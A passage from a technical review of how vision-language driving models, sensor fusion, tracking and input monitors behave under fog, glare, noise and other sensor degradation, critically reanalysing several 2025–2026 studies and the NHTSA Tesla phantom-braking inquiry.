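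Xie and colleagues knew about this risk. In the dataset they started from, 78.6% of behaviour answers were "going straight", so they resampled the questions to balance the answers. But they also favoured questions that GPT-4o could answer correctly, reasoning that the image must then contain enough evidence. If GPT-4o had guessed some of those answers from the text, this selection would have kept the questions that are easiest to guess.

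Three models lost 20 points or more on the surroundings questions, and two of them fell below random choice. They may have declined to answer, which would be a sensible response to a black image, but the accuracy metric counts a refusal as an error. Scores on the written answers varied just as widely. On questions about what other road users would do next, GPT-4o kept 96% of its clean-image score when given black images, while Qwen2-VL 72B fell from 49.4 to 5.6.

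Models can recognise many corruptions when asked. Qwen2-VL 7B correctly named the weather corruption in 77% of cases. When Xie and colleagues mentioned the corruption in a driving question, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 9 points in fog and 13 in darkness, and some models replied that they could not tell how an object was moving. Without the mention, they usually answered as if the image were clear. The wording alone may explain part of this change, because the word "fog" could prompt a cautious reply to any image. Adding the same words to questions about clean images would test this.

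The DriveBench models date from 2023 and 2024, but later ones behave similarly outside driving. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 with questions about images that were not supplied. In more than 60% of cases on average, the models described visual details without expressing any doubt. On six general and medical benchmarks, four such models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy without the images. GPT-5.1's accuracy dropped when it was told that there was no image and asked to guess. A model's behaviour thus depends on whether it has been told that the image is missing, and nobody in a moving car will tell it that the camera has failed.

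In *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026) changed only the weather in a scene, adding fog, rain or snow to 24 clear daytime images. They asked six open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters yes-or-no driving questions. Changing the weather altered 29% of the answers on average, ranging from 13% for Moondream 2B to 39% for PaliGemma 3B. These rates are hard to interpret alone, because some answers, such as whether a traffic light is red, should stay the same. PaliGemma had the highest rate but was less accurate overall than LLaVA-OneVision, at 67% against 78%.

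All six models were more accurate at night than on clear days. Gangisetty and colleagues suggest that the models exploit a regularity in the questions, because the answer to questions like "should the driver turn on the headlights?" is usually yes at night. That explanation fits Moondream, which tends to answer yes and scored 80% at night but 37% on clear days, better than it fits SmolVLM, which tends to answer no and was still 10 percentage points more accurate at night. Darkness may also just be easy to recognise.

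### Changed explanations in Alpamayo R1

A wrong answer to a question does not move a car, but a VLA's output can. Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *Lost in Fog*, tested Alpamayo R1 on 1,996 recorded driving scenes. Both work at NVIDIA, which built the model. They ran each scene with clean images and with eight perturbations, applied to all cameras at once. They measured the average distance between the predicted path and the one the car really took, which was 2.00 metres with clean images. They also compared each perturbed output with the clean one:

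| Perturbation | Average error (m) | Explanation changed | Path deviation over 5 m |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Noise, level 10 | 2.01 | 18.1% | 18.8% |
| Light fog | 2.06 | 16.9% | 18.1% |
| Bright | 2.06 | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Dark | 2.06 | 39.0% | 51.7% |
| Noise, level 30 | 2.07 | 35.0% | 48.5% |
| Heavy fog | 2.09 | 33.8% | 47.3% |
| Noise, level 50 | 2.16 | 45.4% | 61.0% |
| Noise, level 70 | 2.30 | 52.7% | 70.6% |

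The path deviated from the clean one by an average of 4.1 metres when the explanation stayed the same and 21.8 metres when it changed. Any changed word counted, but almost all the changes involved the action or an object. In one scene, the model's explanation first called for keeping its distance from the vehicle directly ahead. Under heavy noise, the explanation became a false clear, which called for keeping its lane because nothing needed attention.

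Priyadershi and Frtunikj report that the model made such statements with essentially the same confidence whether the images were clean or corrupted. They do not report word probabilities, so this finding concerns only how confident the wording sounds. The training data may be partly responsible. The designers of Alpamayo R1 wanted explanations that name a specific decision and its cause, and they criticised earlier datasets for vague advice to "be cautious". Training on definite explanations gives a model few examples of saying that it cannot see.

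The deviations are smaller than they sound. Priyadershi and Frtunikj define the deviation as the norm of the difference between the two paths, which for 64 points is

$$D=\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{64}\lVert p_t-p'_t\rVert^2}$$

where $p_t$ and $p'_t$ are the positions in the clean and perturbed paths. The typical distance per point, as a root mean square, is therefore $D/\sqrt{64}=D/8$. A deviation of 5 metres means about 0.6 metres per point, and 21.8 metres means about 2.7.

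The published averages confirm that $D$ cannot be an average distance per point. Its mean over all perturbed runs is about 10 metres. But the clean and perturbed paths were on average 2.0 and 2.1 metres from the real path, so their average distance from each other could be at most about 4.1 metres.

This weakens the paper's claim that a deviation above 5 metres is enough for a car to leave its lane, or even cross several, at motorway speed. A motorway lane is about 3.5 metres wide. The difference may also lie along the lane rather than across it. If the two paths differed only by a constant acceleration of 0.07 metres per second squared, far less than gentle braking, $D$ would reach 5 metres and the cars would be 1.4 metres apart after 6.4 seconds. By the same calculation, the average deviation after a changed explanation corresponds to an acceleration difference of 0.3 metres per second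 squared and a final gap of 6 metres. A 6-metre sideways gap would be dangerous, but $D$ does not measure direction.

The perturbed paths were also almost as accurate as the clean ones, with the average error rising by only 0.30 metres even at the highest noise level. Many deviations must therefore have replaced one imperfect path with another about as good. The model chooses its words partly at random, and although Priyadershi and Frtunikj fixed the random seed, a slight change in a word's probability can still change which word is chosen and alter everything that follows. Rerunning the clean images with different seeds would show how much of the variation is unrelated to degradation.

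The results also do not establish that the new explanation caused the new path, as the paper acknowledges, since both could follow from the same damaged features. Cutting the explanation to a single token raised the average error from 2.06 to 2.33 metres, so writing an explanation seems to help the model plan, even with degraded images. But the cut also removed the extra computation of generating text, which might explain some of the benefit.

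### Explanation changes as an alarm, and input filters

Priyadershi and Frtunikj also tested whether a changed explanation could serve as an alarm for a path deviation above 5 metres. Their published rates imply these results for every 1,000 scenes:

| Perturbation | Deviations over 5 m | Caught | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Noise, level 10 | 188 | 148 | 40 | 33 |
| Heavy fog | 473 | 284 | 189 | 54 |
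| Noise, level 70 | 706 | 447 | 259 | 80 |

The alarm improved most on chance under mild noise, when large deviations were least common. Under mild noise, 82% of alarms were correct, compared with the 19% expected from random alarms, since 19% of scenes had a large deviation. Under the heaviest noise, 85% were correct, compared with 71% expected from random alarms.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest that under heavy noise the language part of the model falls back on likely text, while the path depends more directly on the damaged images. Dark images changed 39% of the explanations but barely affected the average error, which they suggest is because the car's recent motion kept the path steady. The path may therefore also fall back on other information when the images are poor.

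A vehicle could not use this alarm as tested, because the alarm needs the explanation for a clean image of the same moment. The paper proposes comparing explanations from successive frames, or training a small classifier to predict large deviations from the explanation alone, but tests neither. Comparing frames could miss fog present from the start of the journey, since the explanations might be consistently wrong. Input monitors avoid this problem by checking the sensor data directly.

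Cleaning the images did not help much either. Of the six standard filters tested, which smooth or compress an image, the best reduced the average deviation by 0.7 metres, from about 22, and none of the improvements was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The starting deviation is twice the average in the main experiment, so the filter test probably used a harder set of scenes.

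Filters appeared to reduce deviations by 9.8 metres where they had been above 30 metres, and to increase them by 7.9 metres where they had been below 10 metres. Priyadershi and Frtunikj conclude that a system should filter only badly degraded images. But chance could produce the same pattern. If a filter only made the model generate its text again, the largest deviations would tend to shrink and the smallest would tend to grow.

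### Accuracy and confidence in five newer models

*Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, 2026) measured calibration, which DriveBench and the Alpamayo R1 study did not. It tested five newer models on four sets of driving questions, with artificial glare, fog, motion blur and patches of blur that imitate an obstructed lens. It also measured how well uncertainty separated right answers from wrong ones, using AUROC, where 100 means perfect separation and 50 is no better than chance.

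The clearest losses came from glare on NuScenes-QA-mini, a set of 1,117 questions about which objects are present, how many there are and what they are doing. Each cell gives the percentage for clean images and then for glare:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.1 → 29.5 | 49.5 → 63.4 | 67.0 → 60.0 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 38.0 → 29.8 | 54.7 → 63.3 | 63.5 → 55.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 44.5 → 37.2 | 29.5 → 40.4 | 64.7 → 52.1 |
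| Alpamayo-1.5-10B | 50.0 → 45.1 | 19.1 → 21.9 | 51.7 → 55.2 |
| DriveFusionQA-4B | 35.3 → 36.4 | 23.8 → 22.0 | 61.6 → 54.9 |

Under glare, Qwen3.5-9B lost 12.6 points of accuracy, and its ECE rose by 13.9. ECE is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so the model's average confidence was at most 91.6% on clean images and 92.9% under glare. Mammen and colleagues also report the Brier score, another measure of error in the probabilities, which also fits a confidence of roughly 90% in both conditions. The model answered more than two-thirds of the questions incorrectly under glare, yet its average confidence was apparently about the same as on clean images.

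On DrivingVQA, whose questions come from French driving theory tests, no corruption changed any model's accuracy by more than about two points. Similar results in DriveBench suggested that models were guessing, and some DrivingVQA questions may also be answerable from driving knowledge alone. AUROC was between 49 and 57, even on clean images, so the models' uncertainty hardly separated right answers from wrong ones.

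Mammen and colleagues conclude that the models were not only guessing and could still make some use of the degraded images, because AUROC on NuScenes-QA-mini stayed above chance for three of the five models under several corruptions. This argument is not decisive. Their uncertainty score combines the spread of the answer probabilities with an estimate of how much the image contributed, and the spread could separate easy questions from hard ones even if the model ignored the image.

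The fall in accuracy is better evidence for their view. Qwen3.5-9B lost 12.6 points when glare covered part of the image, so it must have used the clean images for at least some questions. Mammen and colleagues report no test with blank images, so it is unknown how many of its remaining correct answers still depended on the image. DriveFusionQA-4B seems more likely to have been guessing, since its accuracy rose slightly under all four corruptions while its AUROC fell.

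Mammen and colleagues also tried visual evidence augmentation, which uses the model's own attention to strengthen the parts of the image that seem relevant. Under glare, it raised Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on NuScenes-QA-mini by 5.4 points, less than half of the drop caused by glare, but it made LLaVA-OneVision-7B less accurate. On DrivingVQA, it raised Alpamayo-1.5's accuracy by about 7 points but made its confidence less well calibrated.

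### Invented objects, omissions and caution

Expectations learned from text can lead a model to mention objects that are not in an image or omit objects that are. *Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation* (Cheng and Li, 2026) tested Qwen2-VL on images of city streets. On clean images, 12% of the kinds of object the model mentioned were not in the image. Medium motion blur raised this to 20%, but hiding part of the image behind a rectangle lowered it to between 7% and 9%.

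Omissions were far more common. The model left out at least one kind of safety-critical object, such as pedestrians or traffic signs, in 72% of clean images and 86% of heavily blurred ones. Most of the published rates are multiples of 2%, which suggests about 50 images per condition, so the difference may be only seven images.

Cheng and Li also asked Qwen2-VL whether it was safe to proceed, and report that it failed at least 98% of the time in every condition. However, their software could extract a yes or no from only 2 to 22% of the model's replies and counted the rest as failures, even though an uncertain reply to a badly degraded image may be correct.

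In real bad weather, models can choose caution without knowing what the sensors show. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ObsDriveBench*, used recordings in fog, rain, sleet and snow, along with some in normal weather, and supplied the lidar and radar data as overhead pictures. They asked models whether a given sensor could observe an object fully, partly or not at all. They also asked for a suitable action when visibility was poor, and whether a proposed path was safe:

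| Model | What a sensor can observe | Cautious action | Safety of a path |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 43.6% | 92.2% | 54.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.5% | 99.8% | 72.3% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 12.2% | 99.6% | 42.5% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro may have had an advantage because Yan and colleagues used it to refine the labels and questions before people checked them. Alpamayo-1.5's 12.2% is lower than expected from random choice among three levels, so problems with the answer format may have contributed.

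The near-perfect scores for cautious action do not require good perception. If slowing down is almost always the right option in these questions, a model can learn that from text and choose it without using the image. On the road, the same habit would make a car slow down for no reason in clear weather. Judging a particular path requires knowing where the hazards are, and GPT-5 and Alpamayo-1.5 judged paths correctly only about half the time.

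## How errors pass through sensor fusion, tracking and planning

The software in most automated vehicles combines data from several sensors, a step known as fusion, and links detections from successive frames into tracks before the planner uses them. Either step can remove an error, but it can also pass the error on with higher confidence.

### Fusing a degraded sensor

Early fusion combines sensor data before a network interprets it, for example by giving each lidar point the colour of the camera pixel in the same direction. If mud covers part of the camera lens, the lidar points in that part of the view take on the colour of the mud. The detector receives one mixed input, so it is hard to trace a wrong output to one sensor later in the system.

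Feature-level fusion gives each sensor its own encoder and combines the features. Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* that existing networks of this kind weight features by their content, not by the sensor's physical condition. Features from a damaged patch can therefore spread through the combined data.

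Late fusion gives each sensor its own detector and combines the object lists. Disagreements stay visible, but the fusion software may know nothing about a sensor's condition beyond its scores. If the sensors' errors are independent, the odds of a pedestrian after fusion are

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times L_{\text{camera}}\times L_{\text{other}}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of views with a pedestrian and each $L$ is a likelihood ratio. Take the earlier detector, whose pedestrian feature has a ratio of 200 in clear weather but only 3 in fog when it fires. When it stays off, the ratios are about 0.1 and 0.5. With pedestrians in 5% of views, fusion software that still uses the clear-weather ratios in fog gets these results:

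| Camera | Other sensor | Fused probability | Correct probability |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Feature fires | Lidar finds nothing ($L=0.1$) | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| Feature stays off | Radar finds an object ($L=100$) | 0.35 | 0.72 |

At an operating threshold of 0.5, the vehicle would react to an object that wasn't there in the first case and ignore a probable pedestrian in the second. The other sensor was right both times, but the camera's overconfident output outweighed it.

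### When sensors fail together

One response is to act only when two sensors agree. Suppose a camera and a lidar each raise a false alarm in 1% of frames. If the alarms are independent, they coincide in 0.01% of frames.

Now suppose that half of each sensor's false alarms fall in the 5% of frames with fog. Each sensor then has a false-alarm rate of 10% in fog and about 0.53% elsewhere. Even if the alarms are independent within each kind of weather, the joint rate is

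$$0.05\times0.10^2+0.95\times0.0053^2\approx0.0005$$

Joint alarms occur in about 0.05% of frames, five times the rate expected if the alarms were independent, and 95% of them occur in fog. The true figure would be higher if the same patch of spray or mist triggered both sensors, and lower if the software also required both sensors to put the object in the same place.

Requiring agreement also adds misses, because either sensor can veto a real object. Suppose that each sensor misses 5% of objects, and that half of those misses fall in the same foggy frames:

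| | Act if both report | Act if either reports |
|---|---:|---:|
| False alarms, independent | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| False alarms, shared fog | 0.05% | 1.95% |
| Misses, independent | 9.75% | 0.25% |
| Misses, shared fog | 8.7% | 1.3% |

In the foggy frames, a vehicle that required the camera and lidar to agree would miss 75% of objects, and one that accepted a report from either sensor would miss 25%. Replacing the lidar with a radar would weaken this link between the sensors' errors, since fog hardly affects radar. Adding a second camera would do much less, because fog would degrade both cameras.

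### Weighting each part of the sensor data

Tao and colleagues tried to make fusion depend on the condition of each part of the sensor data. They added eight kinds of artificial fault to simulated camera images and five to lidar data. For every pixel, their software recorded the damage as a number $M$ between 0 (untouched) and 1 (destroyed). The camera and lidar networks learned to output an uncertainty estimate $V$ alongside their usual predictions, with the target

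$$V_{\text{target}}=V_{\text{clean}}\,e^{\alpha M}$$

With $\alpha=3$, a destroyed pixel should have about 20 times its clean uncertainty. The fusion stage then multiplies the features in each cell of the image or lidar map by

$$A=t\,e^{-\eta V}$$

Here $\eta$ is a learned strength and $t$ is the sensor's share of trust, which depends on how uncertain the camera data is compared with the lidar data. If $\eta$ were 0.5, the exponential would be 0.61 for a clean cell with $V=1$ and 0.002 for a muddy one with $V=12$. The vehicle could then ignore the mud and still use the rest of the image.

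The team tested the method in the CARLA driving simulator on 36 routes averaging 1.5 kilometres. The test was closed-loop, meaning that the network's output moved the car and so changed what the sensors recorded next. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for each infraction, such as a collision or a red light. TransFuser is an established network that fuses camera and lidar features:

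| System | Camera corrupted | Lidar corrupted | Both corrupted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Corrupted sensor alone | 18.4 | 16.8 | – |
| Equal-weight fusion | 14.7 | 16.2 | 10.8 |
| TransFuser | 32.1 | 36.4 | 24.5 |
| Variance-guided fusion | 42.6 | 44.9 | 38.2 |

Variance-guided fusion scored highest all three times, but none of its gains over TransFuser is statistically significant on its own by an ordinary t-test on the published figures. Each figure comes from three runs, and the standard deviations for the two best systems are about 5 to 7 points.

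The comparison also does not test the undamaged sensor on its own, so the results do not show whether weighted fusion works better than switching off a damaged camera. Tao and colleagues state that all the systems shared the same training data, but not whether the rival systems also trained on the artificial faults. If the rivals did not, some of the gain could come from training on the faults and not from the weighting.

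The uncertainty estimates rose at least threefold for 12 of the 13 fault types, but by only about 10% for a colour shift, which was also the mildest fault. When the team degraded both sensors together, the weight on the lidar features fell sharply while the weight on the camera features kept rising. The two weights add up to one, so if the lidar's uncertainty rises faster, the camera's weight increases even as its images get worse.

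The method fails under total signal loss. The uncertainty estimate still rises, to 37 times its clean value for the camera and 58 times for the lidar, but the network can no longer identify any cells worth keeping. A separate estimate of uncertainty for the whole planned path still reflects the planning error. Tao and colleagues recommend adding an external check on sensor health or a fallback policy for complete outages. They have not yet tested the method on a real vehicle, where dirt and faults may look different from the artificial ones.

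### Tracking over several frames

A tracker links detections from successive frames, estimates each object's speed and predicts where it should appear next. To filter out brief errors, it might confirm an object only after detecting it in at least three of five frames. If detections in different frames were independent, the rule would have these effects:

| Cause of the detections | Detected per frame | Confirmed in five frames |
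|---|---:|---:|
| Random noise | 1% | 0.001% |
| Pedestrian in clear air | 90% | 99% |
| Pedestrian in fog | 60% | 68% |
| Smear on the lens | 90% | 99% |

The rule removes almost all the random phantoms, but it confirms the smear as readily as it confirms a clearly visible pedestrian. It also confirms some real pedestrians in fog late or not at all. At ten frames per second, a car travelling at 25 metres per second covers 12.5 metres in five frames.

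A tracker can assign too high a probability to a persistent phantom if it treats every frame as independent evidence. In the fog example, one detection has a likelihood ratio of 3 and justifies a probability of 0.14. Five independent detections would have a combined ratio of $3^5=243$, which would raise the probability to 0.93. But if the same lamp post caused all five, the later frames added almost no evidence and the probability should still be about 0.14.

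Dirt on a lens can also make tracking software report a plausible path for a vehicle that isn't there. A parked vehicle grows in the image as the car approaches it, but a smear keeps the same size and position, so software that estimates distance from the image could interpret the smear as a vehicle ahead travelling at the car's own speed. The fusion software could reject that track if it gave enough weight to radar or lidar data showing no vehicle there.

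Tracking helps with short gaps in detection because the software can keep predicting the position of a vehicle that glare briefly hides. The prediction gets less reliable with time, however, and the tracker eventually deletes an object that remains undetected. If the glare lasts that long, the vehicle disappears from the object list, which can result in a false clear.

### From a wrong object list to a collision

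The effect of a wrong object list depends on how the planner uses it. Nascimento and colleagues simulated a car crossing a one-way street with no traffic lights, where five vehicles approaching from the left had the right of way. The car's control software estimated when each vehicle would reach the crossing and aimed for a gap. The team altered the information sent to that software in 9,661 runs and left it unaltered in 8,695. Both sets included ordinary sensor error.

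The published odds imply that collisions occurred in about 13 of every 1,000 unaltered runs. For the six types of error, the figures are:

| Error | Change to the object list | Odds ratio | Collisions per 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Missed detection | Removes a vehicle | 5.20 | 63 |
| Blind region | Removes all vehicles within a 40–60° sector | 4.92 | 60 |
| Angular drift | Rotates positions by 5–25° | 2.52 | 32 |
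| Phantom | Adds a vehicle | 2.23 | 28 |
| Delay | Sends data 0.29 or 0.58 seconds late | 1.81 | 23 |
| Linear drift | Changes all distances by the same random percentage | 1.46 | 19 |

The result for linear drift was not statistically significant. Errors that hid vehicles were the most dangerous, but the scenario may understate the danger of phantom detections. No vehicle followed the simulated car, so unnecessary braking could not cause a rear-end collision. The collision count also leaves out runs in which the car stopped and never found a gap.

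Details of the scenario mattered as much as the type of error. Rotating the perceived positions 25 degrees to the right raised the odds of a collision more than sevenfold, while rotating them to the left had no significant effect. Removing or inventing one of the first two vehicles raised the odds five- to sixfold, but doing so with the third vehicle lowered them to about a quarter of the baseline. A delay of 0.29 seconds had no significant effect, but one of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds. With the longer delay, a vehicle crossing at the top speed of 54 kilometres per hour is almost 9 metres from where the software places it.

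Nascimento and colleagues also compared intermittent errors with errors that could last for a whole run, and found odds ratios of 2.34 and 3.86 respectively. The second figure greatly understates the effect of a lasting error because, on average, only about 18% of these runs had one. Whether a run had one was determined at its start, with a probability between 1% and 50%. If the runs without one crashed at the baseline rate, roughly one in five runs with a lasting error ended in a collision.

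The same calculation also casts doubt on the study's distance result. The closest distance between the car and another vehicle averaged 8.62 metres in the unaltered runs and 1.73 metres less in the runs meant to test lasting errors. For 18% of those runs to account for the whole difference, their average would have to fall by 9.5 metres, which is more than the full 8.62 metres. Something besides the injected errors must therefore have differed between the two sets of runs.

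The collision results are more convincing because the odds of a collision did not differ significantly from the baseline at error probabilities of 1% and 5%, but rose to 8.5 times the baseline at 50%. However, they come from one crossing and a deliberately simple control system. A planner with a good tracker might ignore many of the brief errors.

### Phantom braking in Teslas

The largest public record of phantom braking comes from drivers' complaints. NHTSA opened its Tesla inquiry in February 2022 after receiving 354 complaints in nine months about Model 3 and Model Y cars from 2021 and 2022. When it closed the inquiry on 29 June 2026, NHTSA had counted 1,182 complaints sent to it directly and 25,731 reports from Tesla.

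The speed losses of 10 to 20 miles per hour typically took one to three seconds, so the deceleration could have been anywhere from 1.5 metres per second squared, which is gentle braking, to 8.9, which is nearly an emergency stop. Many drivers described sunny weather and shadows on the road. A camera system could mistake a shadow for an obstacle, but NHTSA did not identify in its closing document what the software had detected.

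NHTSA found that some of the behaviour in Tesla's data aligned with the company's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. This suggests a link between the switch and phantom braking, but the inquiry covered only cars from 2021 and 2022, and complaints to the agency also rose around recalls and media coverage. Tesla released software updates aimed at the problem in February and March 2022. Incident reports later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. If the updates caused the decline, Tesla reduced phantom braking through software, without restoring radar. Drivers may also have stopped reporting the braking because they had grown used to it.

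NHTSA closed the case partly because the demonstrated hazard was low, but stated that it had not ruled out a defect. Drivers typically pressed the accelerator to override the braking. A driverless car has nobody to do that, so the absence of crashes is weak evidence of how dangerous the same error would be in a robotaxi.

### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, defended the company's use of cameras alone in an August 2025 post: "Lidar and radar reduce safety due to sensor contention" (quoted in Electrek, 2025). Musk's point is that when sensors disagree, the software has to choose which one to rely on and may choose the wrong one.

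The fog example shows that this can happen. In tests by Tao and colleagues, equal-weight fusion of a corrupted camera and a clean lidar also scored lower (14.7) than the corrupted camera alone (18.4). That gap is well within the variation between runs, but the clean lidar did not help this system. The two better fusion methods scored much higher in the same conditions, which suggests that the problem lies in how a system combines its sensors rather than in having more than one.

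In February, Waymo (2026) described driverless service on an expanding network of freeways, using cameras, lidar and radar together. Musk's further claim, that sensor contention is the reason Waymo's robotaxis "can't drive on highways", is therefore out of date.

The case for using several kinds of sensor is that each has different weaknesses. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, argues that weak sensing makes safety improvements level off too early for a fully autonomous car meant to be much safer than a person, according to Slashdot's *Waymo CEO Explains Why Camera-Only Self-Driving Falls Short*. Dolgov accepts that cameras may be enough to roughly match human drivers or to build an assistance product. Extra sensors also help when something such as a leaf blocks a camera. Sterling Anderson, who once led Tesla's Autopilot programme and now works for General Motors, makes a similar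 case in an interview covered by Playtech's *Fostul șef Tesla Autopilot critică dur strategia lui Elon Musk*. Anderson notes that radar measures relative speed directly and can keep working in dense fog, dust or glare. General Motors is developing a system that uses cameras, radar and lidar.

Darkness weakens every camera on a car at once, so comparing one camera with another would reveal little. In October, the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala (2026) reported that Musk said the main obstacle to longer robotaxi hours in Austin was detecting animals in the dark, such as grey kittens on grey asphalt. The service had just extended its closing time from 10 to 11 p.m., while Waymo's cars can operate around the clock. Lidar supplies its own light and can detect a kitten by its shape and height above the road, although a small animal returns few points at long range.

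Removing lidar and radar ends the disagreement between sensors, but it does not correct camera errors, and it removes a sign that something may be wrong. A camera-only system has to detect from its own images when they are no longer good enough. The crashes in glare and dust that NHTSA has investigated suggest that Tesla's software did not always do so in time.

None of this measures how much safety each sensor adds. In August, Waymo (2026) cited more than 200 million miles of driving as proof that safe operation at scale needs more than cameras, but its cars drove those miles with all their sensors. Comparing Waymo's record with Tesla's would not isolate the sensors' effect either, because the companies also differ in software and in where and when their cars operate. A better test would be to train the same driving system with and without lidar and radar and compare the versions on the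 same routes, in clear and degraded conditions.

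## Checking whether the sensor data can be trusted

An input monitor checks whether sensor data is good enough to use. It is separate from the detector and runs alongside it, often on the same images. When the monitor raises an alarm, the vehicle can warn the driver, slow down or give more weight to another sensor.

### Why the detector's own score is not enough

The simplest alarm, one that goes off when the detector's confidence scores fall, can miss degraded input because the scores can stay high in fog and an object that the detector misses has no score. The average score in a frame can even rise as the view gets worse. Suppose a detector in clear air reports five nearby cars at 0.9 and five distant ones at 0.6, an average of 0.75. If fog then hides the distant cars and lowers the nearby scores to 0.8, the detector has lost half the cars, but its average has risen to 0.80.

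Aher (2026), in *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis*, tested average confidence as an alarm for the YOLOv8n detector. As images got worse, average confidence closely followed the detector's average precision, with a correlation of 0.90, but it gave no warning before average precision had fallen by 20%.

*Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) found a similar weakness in a segmentation network, which assigns a class to every pixel. The paper tested whether the network's output scores could be used to tell foggy street images from clear ones. Three standard methods had an AUROC between 0.49 and 0.64, where 0.5 is chance. GradNorm, a method that analyses the network's internal activations and gradients, reached 0.98. The fog therefore affected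 the network's internal calculations, but the output scores mostly did not reflect this. A carmaker that buys its perception software from a supplier may not have access to those calculations.

Correcting the detector's scores, which the next section covers, cannot add a score for an object the detector never reported. An alarm based on changes in a driving model's explanation also depends on the model it is meant to check.

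### Monitors trained on named degradations

One kind of input monitor learns from images with known damage. Aher applied twelve artificial degradations, at severities from 0 to 1, to clear images from the driving dataset KITTI. Aher then trained a network, without using the detector's results, to estimate the severity of each degradation from a single image and mark the affected areas.

The severities combine into a health index:

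$$H=\prod_{i=1}^{12}(1-s_i)^{k_i}$$

$s_i$ is the estimated severity of degradation $i$, and $k_i$ is a weight that Aher chose to reflect its risk. An undamaged image has an index of 1. The weight is 1.84 for an obstructed lens, 1.30 for fog and 0.76 for image compression. At a severity of 0.3, fog alone lowers the index to $0.7^{1.30}\approx0.63$, and an obstruction alone lowers it to 0.52. Because the terms multiply, one severe fault can bring the index close to 0 even if everything else is fine, whereas an average over the twelve degradations would dilute that fault's effect.

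On the artificial images, the estimated index differed from the true one by an average of 0.064. Aher set the alarm at 0.8 and counted the detector as having failed when its average precision fell by 20%. The lead is the difference in severity between the alarm and the failure:

| Degradation | Lead before detector failure | Correlation of index with average precision |
|---|---:|---:|
| Compression | 0.90 | 0.70 |
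| Snow | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Fog | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Lens obstruction | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Rain | 0.30 | 0.99 |
| Low light | 0.30 | 0.99 |
| Motion blur | 0.10 | 0.98 |
| Exposure shift | No failure | 0.90 |
| Glare | No failure | 0.89 |
| Dark image corners | No failure | 0.75 |
| Sensor noise | No failure | 0.73 |
| Defocus | No failure | −0.91 |

The monitor raised an alarm before all seven failures, with an average lead of 0.47. It also raised an alarm for the five degradations that never made the detector fail. These false alarms are unavoidable because the formula brings the index to 0 at full severity for every degradation, whether or not the detector fails. For defocus, the detector's average precision even tended to be higher when the index was lower.

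The long leads may be partly due to an overly sensitive monitor. Aher tested severities in steps of 0.1, so a lead of 0.90 for compression means the alarm went off at a severity of 0.1 or less. The true index at 0.1 is 0.92, which Aher labels healthy. Raising the alarm threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 should also have made each of the seven warnings come one step earlier, but the average lead stayed at 0.47. A monitor that reacted to almost any visible damage would explain both results. Aher does not report a false-alarm rate for undamaged images, which would help settle this.

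Aher reports a correlation of 0.95 between the index and average precision for the seven degradations that caused failures, compared with 0.90 for the detector's confidence. The seven correlations in the table average 0.83, so the 0.95 must come from a different calculation, and it is unclear whether the 0.90 covers the same seven degradations. The evidence that the index gives earlier warning than confidence does is stronger than the evidence that it tracks performance better.

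Without further training, the monitor also recognised fog, rain and snow in real photographs with a balanced accuracy of 84.2%. This shows that it learned more than features specific to the artificial damage, but identifying the weather is easier than predicting when a detector will fail. The twelve degradations do not include dead pixels, wipers or misaligned cameras, so a tilted camera could pass the check because its image is still sharp.

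### Monitors that measure distance from familiar data

The other kind of monitor learns what ordinary images look like and flags those that differ, so it needs no list of faults. Keser and colleagues built such monitors from vision foundation models, large networks pretrained on broad collections of images. The foundation model turns each image into a list of numbers, $f$. The simplest monitor compares this list with the average for the training images, $\bar f$:

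$$c(x)=\frac{f\cdot\bar f}{\lVert f\rVert\,\lVert\bar f\rVert}$$

A score of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction, and a low score triggers an alarm. But ordinary images can form several groups, such as tunnels and open roads, and their average may resemble none of them. A Gaussian mixture describes the training images as several overlapping clouds of points. A normalising flow learns a reversible transformation that turns the images' irregular distribution into a standard bell-shaped one. Both methods estimate how common images like the new one were in training.

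The team set each monitor's threshold so that it accepted 95% of ordinary images, then measured the share of unusual images that it also accepted. The best overall combination used the image encoder of Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects from text descriptions, with a normalising flow. It missed these shares of degraded images:

| Images | Accepted as ordinary |
|---|---:|
| Artificial fog, lighter | 36% |
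| Artificial fog, denser | 0% |
| Artificial lens flare | 5% |
| Artificial raindrops on the lens | 0% |
| Real fog, snow and night | 2–8% |
| Real rain | 35% |

The real images came from the ACDC dataset. Keser and colleagues included clear ACDC images among the ordinary ones, so the monitor could not succeed just by recognising a different camera or country. Real rain may have been harder to detect than artificial rain because it fell in the scene, whereas the artificial drops were on the lens.

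The choice of foundation model mattered a lot. With the same kind of flow, the two best versions of DINOv2, another foundation model, missed 54% and 70% of the denser fog images. This may be because a network trained to recognise the same scene under varied conditions learns to ignore some of the changes a monitor needs to detect. Broad pretraining did not always help. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, missed 25% of the denser fog images, while a foundation model with the same architecture missed 53%.

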